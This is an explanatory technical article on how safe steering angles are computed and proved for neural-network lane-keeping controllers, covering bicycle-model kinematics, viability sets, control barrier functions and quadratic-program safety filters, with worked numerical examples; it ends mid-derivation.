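# Safe and unsafe steering for neural-network driving controllers: how the boundary is computed, proved and used in lane-keeping

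## The car model, the neural-network controller and the meaning of safe

A neural-network driving controller is a trained function that turns measurements of a car and its surroundings into a steering command. In lane-keeping, the command has to keep the car between two lane lines. At any position, heading and speed, only some steering angles are safe, meaning that they leave the car able to stay in its lane. An engineer can use a model of how the car moves to calculate the boundary between safe and unsafe angles. The engineer can then use that boundary to overrule an unsafe command on the road or to prove beforehand that a network never gives one.

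*Lane-Keeping Guardian with Safety Filter* (Vörös, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of a car in a virtual lane 3.5 m wide. The car is 1.8 m wide, with 2.8 m between its axles and 0.6 m of bodywork beyond each axle. Suppose it is travelling at 8 m/s and pointing 3° to the left, with the middle of its rear axle 0.5 m left of the lane's centre line. Its front left corner is then about 17 cm from the left lane line. If a network commands straight wheels, the corner crosses that line about 0.4 seconds later. If the network instead steers 2° to the right, the corner comes less than a centimetre closer to the line before it swings away, but a car that holds this angle puts its front right corner over the right lane line after about two seconds. These times and distances are calculated from the lane equations below, not measured. Whether a steering angle is safe therefore depends on the state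 of the car and on what the controller does next.

Much of the method for computing such a boundary comes from work on obstacle avoidance. *ShieldNN* (Ferlez, Elnaggar and colleagues, 2020) proves that its filter keeps a modelled car out of a fixed disc around an obstacle. The proof does not cover lane lines, and in the paper's simulations the sides of the road did not count as unsafe. A driving network trained with the filter had a curb-hitting rate of 30% at the end of training, against 8% for one trained among the same obstacles without it. Steering away from an obstacle often means steering towards the edge of the road. Lane-keeping therefore needs its own safe set, though the reasoning from a safe set to safe steering angles is the same.

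### States, controllers and networks

The state of a car is the list of numbers that describe it at an instant. The lane example needs only two of them. The lateral position y is how far the rear axle is to the left of the centre line, in metres, and the heading ψ is the angle between the car and the road, positive to the left. The control input is the quantity the driver or computer chooses, which here is the front-wheel angle δ.

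A feedback controller is a rule u = k(x) that maps the current state x to a control input u. It is memoryless if it uses nothing but the current state. Chen, Vörös and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Lane-Keeping with Lag-compensating Control Barrier Functions*, use a very simple one as their starting point:

tan δ = −0.007 y − 0.27 ψ

with y in metres and ψ in radians. A car to the left of the centre line steers right, and so does a car that points left. Joined to the car, the rule forms a closed loop: the state fixes the steering, the steering changes the state, and from any starting point the whole future motion follows. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, add one technical condition, that the closed loop be locally Lipschitz, meaning that nearby states produce nearby rates of change. This ensures that each starting state has exactly one future.

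A neural-network controller replaces the short formula with a longer one whose numbers come from training. Most of the work on steering limits uses ReLU (rectified linear unit) networks. Each unit forms a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive or zero otherwise. As long as no unit switches between zero and non-zero, the whole network is a linear formula plus a constant, so its graph consists of flat pieces that meet at creases. *ShieldNN* also uses a ReLU network for the filter. Since max{a, b} = b + ReLU(a − b), a ReLU network can compute the larger of two steering angles exactly.

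Networks vary greatly in size. *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (2026) has a lane-keeping example whose network has hidden layers of eight and four units. These twelve units have at most 4,096 on-off patterns, so the network has at most 4,096 flat pieces. It models the car's motion and does not steer. It learned from 200,000 samples to predict the car's next position and heading from the present ones and the steering angle. The driving network in the *ShieldNN* experiments was trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and reward. It takes a compressed camera image, the car's speed, acceleration and current steering angle, and the distance and direction of the nearest obstacle, and returns throttle and steering.

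Test drives alone cannot prove that a controller is safe. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) notes that a test checks one input rather than the whole set of admissible inputs, and the states of a car form a continuum. For example, when the opening car starts 0.5 m off centre and pointing 3° left, the two-term formula above commands about 1° to the right. By calculation, the front corner passes some 4 cm inside the line and the car settles back to the middle. If the car starts in the same place pointing 4° left, the corner is over the line in less than half a second. A tester who tried only 3° would miss this failure. Chen and colleagues chose the two coefficients for a similar car at 10 m/s, and in their own simulations the formula alone also let the car leave the lane. A trained network does not even have a simple formula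 to suggest where the next failure might be.

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, estimated that autonomous vehicles would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of injuries and deaths. Waymo (2026) had reached the lower end of that range by September 2026, with 270 million autonomous miles, and its published safety data show 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than its human benchmark. This is strong evidence about how often harm occurs where the cars drive, but it doesn't establish how a car will steer in a state that none of them has yet reached. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says that finding every edge case on the road is impossible.

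### The kinematic bicycle model

Reasoning about all states at once requires equations of motion. The kinematic bicycle model merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one, and assumes that neither slips sideways. It comes in two forms, which track different points on the car and measure position against different references.

The lane form follows the middle of the rear axle on a straight road, at constant speed V:

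dy/dt = V sin ψ

dψ/dt = (V/l) tan δ

Here l is the wheelbase, the distance between the axles. The first equation gives the lateral speed, the part of V that points across the lane. The second gives the yaw rate, or speed of rotation. Each wheel can move only in the direction it points, so the car turns about the point where the lines through the two axles meet. That point is l/tan δ from the middle of the rear axle, and dividing the speed by this radius gives the yaw rate. At 2° of steering, the car in the opening example follows a circle of about 80 m radius and turns by 5.7° per second. A third equation gives progress along the road, which does not affect whether the car is in its lane, so the state reduces to y and ψ.

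The steering angle δ is absent from the first equation because steering moves the rear axle sideways only by changing the heading. If a car points steeply at a nearby line, there may therefore be no steering angle that keeps it from crossing.

The obstacle form follows the car's centre of mass and measures everything relative to an obstacle:

dr/dt = v cos(ξ − β)

dξ/dt = −(v/r) sin(ξ − β) − (v/ℓᵣ) sin β

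dv/dt = a

The distance from the obstacle's centre to the car's centre of mass is r, the speed of the centre of mass is v, the acceleration command is a, and the distance from the centre of mass to the rear axle is ℓᵣ. The relative orientation ξ is the angle between the car's heading and the line that runs outward from the obstacle through the car. The car points directly away from the obstacle at ξ = 0, directly at it at ξ = π, and is side-on at ξ = ±π/2. With straight wheels, dr/dt is v cos ξ, so the distance grows at speed v when ξ = 0 and shrinks at speed v when ξ = π.

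The slip angle β is the angle between where the car points and where its centre of mass is going. The name is unfortunate, since the tyres still do not slip. The centre of mass lies ahead of the rear axle, so in a turn it moves slightly sideways, by an angle that the steering fixes:

β = arctan((ℓᵣ/l) tan δ)

δ and β determine each other, so Ferlez and colleagues treat β as the steering input. Their car has ℓᵣ = 2 m and l = 4 m, and its 45° front-wheel limit corresponds to β of about 26.6°. In the equation for ξ, the first term is the change of direction as the car moves around the obstacle and the second is the car's own rotation.

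The two forms are the same model. The rear axle moves at V = v cos β, and substituting this and the formula for β turns the yaw rate (V/l) tan δ into (v/ℓᵣ) sin β. The lane-keeping and obstacle-avoidance problems differ in their coordinates and, more importantly, in which states are forbidden.

### Safety as staying out of a forbidden set

Ames and colleagues trace the notion of safety to Leslie Lamport's 1977 work on program correctness. Safety means that bad things do not happen, and liveness means that good things eventually do. A controller can satisfy the second without the first. The formula of Chen and colleagues eventually returns the car from the opening example to the centre line even from 4°, but the car enters an unsafe state on the way. *Closing the Loop* (2026) makes the same distinction for systems controlled by a neural network. Its "reach" property requires the system to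 get to a goal, and its "avoid" property requires every trajectory from a given set of starting states to stay out of the unsafe states at each time step.

A car is safe if it never enters a forbidden set of states. For lane-keeping, Vörös and colleagues draw a rectangle around the car and forbid every combination of y and ψ that puts any part of the rectangle outside the lane lines. In *ShieldNN*, the forbidden set is a disc, with r ≤ 4 m in the experiments. *ShieldNN* treats the car as a point, so the radius has to allow for the size of the car's body. With the vehicle used in the experiments, a collision becomes possible at r = 2.3 m.

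Being outside the forbidden set at this moment is not enough. Take the *ShieldNN* car, pointing straight at the centre of the 4 m disc, and let it turn at full lock. Calculation from the model shows that it misses the disc only if it starts at least about 5.5 m from the centre, and any smaller constant angle does worse. At 5 m the car has broken no rule yet, but this manoeuvre can no longer save it. (Speed does not enter the calculation, because the model has no tyre forces.)

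A set of states C is forward-invariant if every trajectory that starts in C stays in C at all later times. Ames and colleagues call a closed-loop system safe with respect to C exactly when C is forward-invariant. If C also contains no forbidden state, a car that starts in C never enters one. This guarantee has no time limit, whereas a simulation covers only the period simulated. Forward invariance depends on the controller as well as the set, because a car that stays in C under one steering rule may leave it under another.

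### Four questions that the word "safe" can hide

A state is safe if some way of steering from then on keeps the car out of the forbidden set forever. Whether a state is safe depends on the car, its steering range and the shape of the lane or obstacle, and does not depend on which controller is used.

"Safe" can also describe a single steering angle in a given state. In the opening example, keeping the wheels straight is unsafe, while steering 2° to the right is safe if the controller later straightens up. Barrier functions, which are functions of the state that stay non-negative on a chosen safe set, turn this into a condition that a computer can check from the present state and angle alone. Waymo describes a looser version of this check, in which a separate AI-based layer compares every proposed trajectory with physical constraints and traffic laws.

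A safety proof for the controller has to cover every state in C, because a single unsafe angle at one state can be enough to invalidate the guarantee. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) gives the general form of such a claim: for every input in a specified set, the network's output lies in a target set. Verifiers usually look for a counterexample, and the claim holds if none can exist. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) proves safety for unlimited time in this way, by showing that every input within an invariant leads to an allowed output. Its networks control a car's acceleration through software that converts three output numbers into a command, so a proof about the network alone would have left out part of the controller.

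A proof that the modelled car is safe may not hold for the real car, because the model may be inaccurate. *ShieldNN* assumes that the steering angle can change instantly, and the basic lane filter that Chen and colleagues examine relies on the same assumption. When they added a 0.3-second lag to the simulated steering, the car left the set that the filter was supposed to keep it in, even though the proof was correct for the car without lag. On the test track, Vörös and colleagues also found that the measured path went slightly outside the safe set in places, but the car stayed in its lane because they had chosen a smaller set than the lane allows.

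## Which states are safe in a lane

A car can be well inside its lane and still be certain to leave it. For example, a car travelling at 27.7 m/s (about 100 km/h) might have 0.9 m of room on each side when centred and a sideways acceleration limit of 0.3 g (2.9 m/s²). If it is 0.5 m left of the centre line, with 0.4 m of room remaining, and points 4° to the left, it will cross the lane line in about a quarter of a second even if it turns right as hard as the limit allows. At 3°, the same turn keeps it in the lane with about 4 cm to spare. (These figures are calculated from the formulas below.) Whether the car is safe therefore depends on its heading as well as its position.

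*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "viability kernel" for the set of states from which some controller can avoid failure for all time. It is the largest safe set, because a car in any state outside it will fail within a finite time, whatever controller it uses.

For most systems, this set has to be found by numerical search. Liniger and Lygeros (2017), in *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory*, describe the standard procedure, which they use to keep miniature race cars on a track. It starts with a list of every state on the track and deletes each one from which no control leads to a state still on the list. Each deletion can leave other states with no such control, so the procedure repeats until nothing changes. In practice it runs on a grid of states, and the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of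 state variables. A car at constant speed on a straight road has only two state variables, y and ψ, and if the car is treated as a point, the set can be written in one line.

### A point car and its turning circle

A point at the middle of the rear axle represents the car, and W is the room on each side when the car is centred and parallel to the lane, equal to half the lane width minus half the car width. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) applies the same subtraction to a simulated Tesla Model 3 in a 3.5 m lane. The car is 2.164 m wide with its mirrors, so W is 0.668 m. For the 1.8 m wide car of Vörös and colleagues, W is 0.85 m in a lane of that width.

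Let R be the radius of the tightest turn the car can make, and suppose that it points to the left, with ψ between 0 and π/2. Its best response is to turn right as tightly as possible until it is parallel to the lane, and then to drive straight. During the turn it follows a circle whose centre has lateral position y − R cos ψ. When it becomes parallel, it is a full radius to the left of that centre, at y − R cos ψ + R. The turn has cost it R(1 − cos ψ) of sideways room. A car that starts inside the lane is thus safe when

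y + R(1 − cos ψ) ≤ W  (for ψ from 0 to π/2)

and, by symmetry, when

−y + R(1 − cos ψ) ≤ W  (for ψ from −π/2 to 0).

This shows that the condition is sufficient. To see that it is also necessary, call the left-hand side of the first inequality Q. The lane equations give its rate of change as sin ψ · (V + R dψ/dt). The car cannot turn right faster than V/R, so the bracket is never negative and Q cannot fall while the car points left. If Q starts above W, it is still above W when the car becomes parallel, and at that moment Q is simply y. A car that never becomes parallel goes on drifting left until it crosses the line. The one remaining escape is a U-turn to the left, but that needs R(1 + cos ψ) of room, which is at least as much for any heading up to π/2. (For steeper headings the U-turn becomes the cheaper option, and so the formula stops there.)

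### From the turning radius to a parabola

At parking speed the steering lock sets R. A front-wheel angle of 35° on a 2.8 m wheelbase gives a radius of 4 m. At higher speeds the limit is the sideways acceleration that the tyres can supply or the passengers will tolerate. A car on a circle of radius R accelerates towards its centre at V²/R, so an acceleration limit a gives R = V²/a. With a = 0.3 g, the acceleration limit sets R above about 3.4 m/s.

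The table shows what the formula gives for W = 0.9 m and a = 0.3 g.

| Speed | Tightest turning radius | Largest safe heading from the centre line | Largest safe heading from 0.5 m left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 34 m | 13.2° | 8.8° |
| 20 m/s | 136 m | 6.6° | 4.4° |
| 27.7 m/s | 261 m | 4.8° | 3.2° |

The last two columns list the largest safe headings to the left. Doubling the speed quadruples the radius but only halves the safe heading, because 1 − cos ψ is roughly proportional to ψ² when ψ is small.

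The condition becomes more familiar in terms of lateral speed, V sin ψ. Since sin²ψ = (1 − cos ψ)(1 + cos ψ), the room that the turn uses is exactly (lateral speed)²/(a(1 + cos ψ)). For small angles 1 + cos ψ is close to 2, and the condition becomes

y + (lateral speed)²/(2a) ≤ W.

The second term is the usual stopping-distance formula applied sideways. At 5° the approximation understates the distance by about 0.2%, which is under 2 mm in this lane.

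Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, arrive at the same parabola without a turning circle. They ask how long the car needs to stop its sideways motion at the greatest allowed acceleration, and how far it drifts in that time. Their lane-keeping barrier is

h = (y_max − sgn(ẏ) y) − ẏ²/(2a_max)

where ẏ is the lateral speed and sgn(ẏ) is +1 for a car drifting left and −1 for one drifting right. For a leftward drift, h ≥ 0 is the inequality above with y_max in place of W. They take y_max as 0.9 m, from a 12-foot lane and a 6-foot car, and their simulation uses the speed and acceleration limit of the opening example. The model behind the barrier is richer than the kinematic one. It has four state variables and includes tyre forces, and it limits the acceleration across the lane rather than across the car's path. At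 small headings the two limits almost coincide.

When the car brakes its sideways motion at exactly a_max, h stays constant, so a car on the boundary stays on it and reaches the lane limit with no lateral speed. The boundary therefore could not lie any further out under this acceleration limit. The condition h ≥ 0 also admits a car that is outside the lane on the right and drifting left, so Ames and colleagues add the requirement |y| ≤ y_max. They prove that if a controller keeps h positive, a car that starts within these limits stays within them, because at the left limit h can be positive only if the car is already moving right.

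Both derivations assume that the turn begins at once. *VLM-CASE* (2026) drops this assumption in a lane-keeping rule adapted from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules for safe distances between vehicles. In its worst case, the car keeps drifting sideways for a response time before it begins to correct. In the 3° case above, a delay of a tenth of a second uses up 14 cm, but the car had only 4 cm to spare. The rule also accounts for braking, because the tyres share their grip between slowing the car and turning it. If a car uses 80% of its grip for braking, only 60% remains for the turn, and the distance needed to stop the drift grows by two thirds. A driver who brakes hard in response to a drift can therefore make a safe state unsafe.

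### Corners and overhangs

A real car has a body, and its corners move across the lane as it turns. A point on the car that is s metres ahead of the rear axle and p metres left of the car's centre line has lateral position y + s sin ψ + p cos ψ. Vörös and colleagues apply this to the corners of a rectangle around the car. Let w be its width, l the wheelbase, l_f and l_r the lengths of bodywork beyond the front and rear axles, and ±y_max the positions of the lane lines. The whole car is inside the lane when

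front left: y + (l + l_f) sin ψ + (w/2) cos ψ < y_max

front right: y + (l + l_f) sin ψ − (w/2) cos ψ > −y_max

rear left: y − l_r sin ψ + (w/2) cos ψ < y_max

rear right: y − l_r sin ψ − (w/2) cos ψ > −y_max

With the test car's dimensions (l = 2.8 m, l_f = l_r = 0.6 m, w = 1.8 m) and y_max = 1.75 m, a car on the centre line can point up to 15.0° to either side before a front corner touches a lane line.

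These four inequalities describe a car that is currently inside the lane. Whether it can stay there depends on how tightly it can turn. The filter of Vörös and colleagues allows tan δ to take any value, so the modelled car can turn its wheels to nearly 90° and pivot almost on the spot about its rear axle. Under that assumption, any car inside the lane at a moderate heading can straighten up in time, so the maximal safe set is the region the four inequalities enclose.

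When the turning radius is limited, the safety condition must account for both the car's body and its turning circle. As a car pointing left turns right, its front left corner first moves outwards, then back in. The corner is furthest out when tan ψ = (l + l_f)/(R + w/2). If the car starts at a steeper angle than this, a calculation like the point-car proof gives the same condition as before, but with W reduced by about (l + l_f)²/(2R + w). At 0.3 g, the reduction is 25 cm at 8 m/s but only 2 cm at 27.7 m/s, where the turning circle almost entirely determines which states are safe.

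A car that starts at a smaller heading is safe whenever all four of its corners are inside the lane. At 8 m/s and 0.3 g, this holds for headings up to about 8.5°. The slow car that started 0.5 m off centre and pointing 4° left was therefore in a safe state. It crossed the line because the simple steering formula of Chen and colleagues did not steer hard enough.

### The ellipse inside the parallelogram

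A barrier function needs a rate of change at every state, but the region inside the four inequalities has sharp corners where two limits meet. One such state occurs when the car is parallel to the left lane line and both of the car's left corners touch it. Steering left would push the front corner over the line, and steering right would swing the tail over it, because the rear overhang moves left as the car rotates right. The car can therefore stay in the lane only by steering straight ahead.

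A set with sharp corners can still have a barrier. *Correctness Guarantees for the Composition of Lane Keeping and Adaptive Cruise Control* (Xu, Grizzle and colleagues, 2016) shows that several smooth functions can be joined into one continuous barrier if, wherever they meet, some control satisfies the conditions for all the functions meeting there. Vörös and colleagues avoid these joins by choosing a smaller set with a smooth edge.

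They first replace sin ψ by ψ and cos ψ by 1. The four curved limits become straight lines:

−W ≤ y + (l + l_f)ψ ≤ W

−W ≤ y − l_r ψ ≤ W

with W = y_max − w/2. Plotted with ψ along one axis and y along the other, these lines enclose a parallelogram. For the test car its tips are at 0.85 m on either side with zero heading, and at headings of ±24° with the rear axle 0.6 m from the centre line on the side away from which the car points. By calculation the whole parallelogram lies inside the exact region for this car, so the straight lines do not admit a state in which a corner is already over the line.

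Into this parallelogram they fit the largest possible ellipse. Their formula for it simplifies to

(y + (l + l_f)ψ)² + (y − l_r ψ)² ≤ W²

and their barrier function h is the right-hand side minus the left, divided by the constant (l + l_f)² + l_r². The two brackets are the same quantities that the straight lines limit. If they serve as the axes of a new plot, the parallelogram becomes a square of side 2W and the ellipse becomes the circle inside it. The change of axes scales all areas by the same factor, so the ellipse keeps π/4 of the parallelogram's area, or about 79%.

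The lost area is not evenly spread:

| State of the test car | Exact geometry | Parallelogram | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest offset at zero heading | 0.85 m | 0.85 m | 0.60 m |
| Largest heading on the centre line | 15.0° | 14.3° | 14.1° |

The ellipse excludes a car that drives parallel to the lane 0.7 m from the centre line, although that car is in no danger. It also excludes the slow car when it is 0.5 m off centre and points 4° left, even though its front corner is still 11 cm inside the line. At 3°, the same car is inside the ellipse. A controller that has to stay inside the ellipse must therefore correct its course earlier than the lane requires.

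One short formula describes the whole elliptical set. The formula's gradient is zero only at the centre of the ellipse, so the barrier condition has a definite direction everywhere on the edge and gives a closed-form steering rule. Chen and colleagues prove that the ellipse gives a valid barrier whenever l + l_f is greater than l_r, meaning that the front bumper is further from the rear axle than the rear bumper is, as in any ordinary car. The proof assumes that steering has no lag and no fixed limit.

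The smaller set also leaves a margin for model errors, and this margin kept the car in its lane on the test track. It is widest when the car is nearly parallel to the lane and thinnest when the car is heading for the line at an angle. At zero heading, a car on the edge of the ellipse is still 25 cm from the line. Where the ellipse meets the side of the parallelogram, at a heading of about 12° to the left and an offset of 0.13 m, the car's front left corner is less than 3 cm from the line.

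A more serious limitation is that the ellipse does not depend on speed. It allows a heading of 14° on the centre line at any speed, whereas the turning circle allows less than 5° at 27.7 m/s and 0.3 g. At motorway speed the ellipse therefore includes many states from which a real car cannot recover, and it also excludes harmless offsets at zero heading. According to the lane equations, a controller may need a front-wheel angle of up to 10° to hold the car inside the ellipse, which gives a turning radius of about 16 m. At 8 m/s this means a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s², about the size of the first correction in the simulation by Vörös and colleagues. At 27.7 m/s it would mean nearly 5 g. They tested at speeds of no more than 10 m/s, and they write that higher speeds need a model with tyre dynamics and flexible steering.

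### Sets between the ellipse and the maximum

Computed sets can account for such limits from the start. Xu and colleagues build a lane-keeping barrier for a car model that includes tyre forces and covers a range of speeds and road curvatures. They cap the steering angle and suggest a limit of two or three degrees at highway speed, although the wheels can physically turn 35°. Their method starts with a standard linear controller and a small set around the lane centre. It then alternates between searching for a better controller with the set's shape fixed and searching for a larger set with the controller fixed. Each round produces a set at least as large as the last. The barrier has to be a polynomial, which keeps it smooth and lets an optimiser check the conditions by writing expressions as sums of squares.

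Restricting the calculation to polynomials shrinks the set of states it can certify as safe. *Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2021) compares three methods on a lane-keeping problem with a simple car model. A Hamilton–Jacobi calculation, which solves a partial differential equation for the maximal safe set, gave the largest set. The backup method, which accepts a state only if one fixed emergency controller can bring the car to safety from there, gave a smaller one. A fourth-degree polynomial gave the smallest. The backup method rejects some safe states if its emergency manoeuvre is too gentle. When the emergency controller steered more aggressively and aimed for a speed of zero, the backup set became almost identical to the Hamilton–Jacobi one. This agrees with the turning-circle argument, in which the hardest available manoeuvre alone determines the boundary.

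The method in *Automaton-based Implicit Controlled Invariant Set Computation for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2021) found lane-keeping sets almost as large as the maximal ones in less than 0.3% of the computing time, as long as the disturbance was small enough. The maximal sets took only 13 to 22 seconds, so for a linear lane model either calculation is practical before the car sets off. In a simulated drive, the two kinds of set led to very similar steering corrections.

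An engineer may prefer a smaller safe set even when a larger one is available. Liniger and Lygeros compared two approximations of the maximal safe set for their race cars. The more cautious one is computed as if the error from the grid always pushed the car the wrong way, and it contains only the states from which the car can stay safe despite that error. Results in simulation and on the track suggested that this set made the cars drive more safely but slightly slowed their laps.

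## Which steering angles are safe at a given state

A safe set is made up of car states, so to judge a network's steering angle, an engineer needs to know how quickly that angle would move the car's state towards the edge of the set. For example, the test car of Vörös and colleagues might be travelling at 8 m/s, 0.5 m left of the centre line and pointing 0.05 radians (2.9°) to the left. Its state is inside their ellipse but close to the edge, and the car is moving towards the left lane line at 0.4 m/s. Only some steering angles will keep the state inside the ellipse.

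### The barrier condition

The barrier function h is positive inside the safe set C, zero on its edge and negative outside. Its rate of change, dh/dt, depends on the state and on the steering. The barrier condition is

dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The engineer chooses α, and the usual choice is α(h) = α₀h, with α₀ a positive constant in units of "per second". Deep inside C, α(h) is large and h may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and on the edge it may not fall at all.

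If the car satisfies the condition everywhere in C, then C is forward-invariant. For α(h) = α₀h the proof takes one line. The condition says that dh/dt ≥ −α₀h, so the product of h and e^(α₀t) never decreases, and therefore

h(t) ≥ h(0) e^(−α₀t)

If h(0) is not negative, the right-hand side never becomes negative, so the car stays in C. With α₀ = 1 per second, h can lose at most 63% of its value in a second. For other choices of α, comparing h with the solution of dz/dt = −α(z) gives the same result. The theorem in the 2019 survey by Ames and colleagues also requires the gradient of h to be nonzero on the edge of C and the controller to be Lipschitz. If the condition also holds outside C, where α(h) is negative, it forces h to rise there, so a car that noise or a modelling error has pushed out of C moves back towards it.

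Nagumo proved in the 1940s that, for a system with a fixed controller, C is forward-invariant exactly when dh/dt ≥ 0 at every point on its edge. But a controller that restricts steering only at the edge has to correct abruptly, and Ames and colleagues point out in their 2016 paper that such control laws are discontinuous and can chatter. Some earlier barrier methods required dh/dt ≥ 0 everywhere, so a car in the middle of its lane could never drift sideways, even by a few centimetres. The term α(h) allows this drift and limits its speed.

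The condition is also necessary, in a weaker sense. If C is closed and bounded and some controller keeps the car in C, then h satisfies the condition for some α, though not necessarily the one an engineer has picked.

### One threshold for the steering

The safe steering set at a state consists of all available steering inputs that satisfy the barrier condition there. In the lane equations it is convenient to treat u = tan δ as the input, because the yaw rate is then simply (V/l)u. By the chain rule,

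dh/dt = A + Bu, with A = (∂h/∂y) V sin ψ and B = (∂h/∂ψ) V/l

A is the rate at which h would change with the wheels straight, and B measures how strongly the steering affects h. The condition becomes A + Bu + α(h) ≥ 0, which has a single threshold:

u_s = −(A + α(h))/B

The safe inputs are those with u ≤ u_s if B is negative and those with u ≥ u_s if B is positive. Since tan δ increases with δ, there is also a single limit on the steering angle δ.

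Multiplied out, the barrier function of the ellipse is

h = −ψ² + bψy + cy² + d

b = −2(l + l_f − l_r)/((l + l_f)² + l_r²)

c = −2/((l + l_f)² + l_r²)

d = (2y_max − w)²/(4((l + l_f)² + l_r²))

Chen and colleagues print a plus sign before l_r in b, but an identity in their appendix holds only with the minus sign that Vörös and colleagues use. With the plus sign, the example car would count as just outside the set.

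The test car's dimensions give b = −0.470, c = −0.168 and d = 0.0606. At y = 0.5 m and ψ = 0.05, h is 0.0044, about 7% of its value at the centre of the ellipse. The derivatives are ∂h/∂y = −0.191 and ∂h/∂ψ = −0.335. At 8 m/s, A is therefore −0.0765 and B is −0.957. With α₀ = 1 per second,

u_s = −(−0.0765 + 0.0044)/(−0.957) = −0.0753

which corresponds to −4.3°. The car has to steer at least 4.3° to the right. With straight wheels, h would fall at 0.0765 per second, about 17 times as fast as the condition allows. A steering angle of 4.3° means a sideways acceleration of about 1.7 m/s², which is well within what tyres can supply on a dry road.

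The threshold leads directly to a correction. Let u_d be the input that the network or driver wants. The filter looks for the nearest input that satisfies the condition:

minimise (u − u_d)² subject to A + Bu + α(h) ≥ 0

This is a quadratic program, an optimisation problem with a quadratic cost and linear constraints. It has only one input and one constraint, so it can be solved without an optimiser. The solution is min{u_d, u_s} if B is negative, max{u_d, u_s} if B is positive, and u_d if B is zero. In the example, the filter leaves a command of 6° to the right unchanged. The simple steering formula of Chen and colleagues would command 1° to the right, and the filter would change this to 4.3° to the right.

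Solving such a program does not by itself make a network safe. *Neural Process-Based Reactive Controller for Autonomous Racing* (2026) describes one that corrects a neural network's steering, but its h uses the shortest distance a laser scanner measures, not the full state. The invariance theorem therefore does not apply, and the guarantee covers only the surroundings as measured at that instant.

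### States where steering has no immediate effect

The threshold formula divides by B, so it does not apply when B is zero. The condition then becomes A + α(h) ≥ 0, which does not depend on the steering angle, so either every angle satisfies it or none does. If the steering angle has no fixed limit, h is a valid barrier function only if this condition holds in every state where B is zero.

A natural first attempt at a lane barrier fails badly. If h = W² − y², then dh/dt = −2yV sin ψ, and B is zero everywhere, because steering changes the position only through the heading. The heading has to be part of h. (Steering lag causes a similar problem for the ellipse, since the command then changes the wheel angle only gradually.)

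Including the heading is not always enough. Kim, Diagne and Krstić (2025), in *Constant-Sum High-Order Barrier Functions for Safety Between Parallel Boundaries*, examine a point that has to stay between two walls and whose acceleration is the control input. At small headings a car in a lane behaves in the same way, with its sideways acceleration as the input. Their standard construction, in lane terms, gives

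h = c₁(W² − y²) − 2yẏ

where ẏ is the lateral speed and c₁ is a positive constant. On the centre line, the steering has no effect on this h, and dh/dt is −2ẏ². A car that crosses the centre line quickly therefore fails the condition however it steers. With W = 0.85 m and both c₁ and α₀ equal to 1 per second, this happens at any lateral speed above 0.6 m/s. Just beside the centre line B is tiny, so the formula asks for enormous steering inputs. In their simulation of a vehicle in a curved corridor, a controller based on this kind of barrier broke down after 2.2 seconds.

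The ellipse avoids this failure. Its B is zero where y = −4.26ψ for the test car. Apart from the centre of the ellipse, these are states in which the car is on one side of the lane and already points back towards the middle. Chen and colleagues prove that on this line

A = (b − 4ac/b)Vψ²

where a = −1 is the coefficient of ψ², and that the bracket is positive for any ordinary car. So h rises whatever the steering does. For example, a car 0.5 m left of centre that points 6.7° to the right satisfies the condition at every steering angle. As the car approaches the line, the threshold moves towards ±90° on the harmless side and excludes less and less.

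This property is specific to this h. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) analyses linear systems that must stay outside an ellipsoid, with a quadratic barrier and no input limits. In that setting, the condition can also fail only where the input has no immediate effect, and a larger α₀ cannot fix such a failure.

Kim, Diagne and Krstić's remedy is to use a separate barrier for each wall:

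h_left = c₁(W − y) − ẏ

h_right = c₁(W + y) + ẏ

The steering now affects both functions in every lane state with a moderate heading, and each function sets one end of the interval of safe inputs. The two functions add up to a constant, 2c₁W, so the interval is not empty if both use the same α₀. For the example car, treated as a point with W = 0.85 m and with c₁ = α₀ = 2 per second, the safe steering angles are between about 0.5° and about 17° to the right. A sharper right turn would send the car towards the other side of the lane too quickly.

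### When the available steering is not enough

So far u could take any value. If the steering range is limited, the safe steering set is the part of the half-line within that range, and it may be empty.

If the example car is in the same position but travelling at 27.7 m/s, with its sideways acceleration limited to 0.3 g, the ellipse requires steering about 4.5° to the right. That would mean a sideways acceleration of 2.2 g. The limit allows only 0.6°, so the safe steering set is empty and the quadratic program has no solution.

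The car may still be able to stay in its lane when the set of safe steering angles is empty. By the turning-circle calculation, an immediate right turn at 0.3 g keeps this car's front corner about 2 mm inside the lane line. The turn takes the car out of the ellipse, because the car is 0.83 m from the centre line when it becomes parallel to the lane, and the ellipse allows only 0.60 m at that point. Raising α₀ to about 52 per second would make the condition solvable at the starting state, but the car would soon reach the edge of the ellipse, where α(h) is zero and α₀ has no effect.

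*Braking within Barriers* (Gacsi, Kiss and Molnar, 2025) therefore distinguishes the constraint set that an engineer writes down from a set in which a vehicle with limited controls can stay. The paper considers braking on a road that is icy on one side, where friction limits the brake forces. It uses the backup method to find a set in which the vehicle can stay. The fixed emergency controller's command is always available there, so the set of safe inputs is never empty, provided the engineer chooses α suitably.

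### The edge of the maximal safe set

The maximal safe set takes the steering range into account, so every state in it has at least one safe steering angle, and states on part of its boundary have only one.

For the point car of the turning circle, the natural barrier for a leftward heading is

h = W − y − R(1 − cos ψ)

where R is again the radius of the tightest turn available. Let δ_max be the steering angle that produces this turn, so that tan δ_max = l/R. With α(h) = α₀h, the barrier condition simplifies to

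tan δ ≤ −tan δ_max · (1 − α₀h/(V sin ψ))

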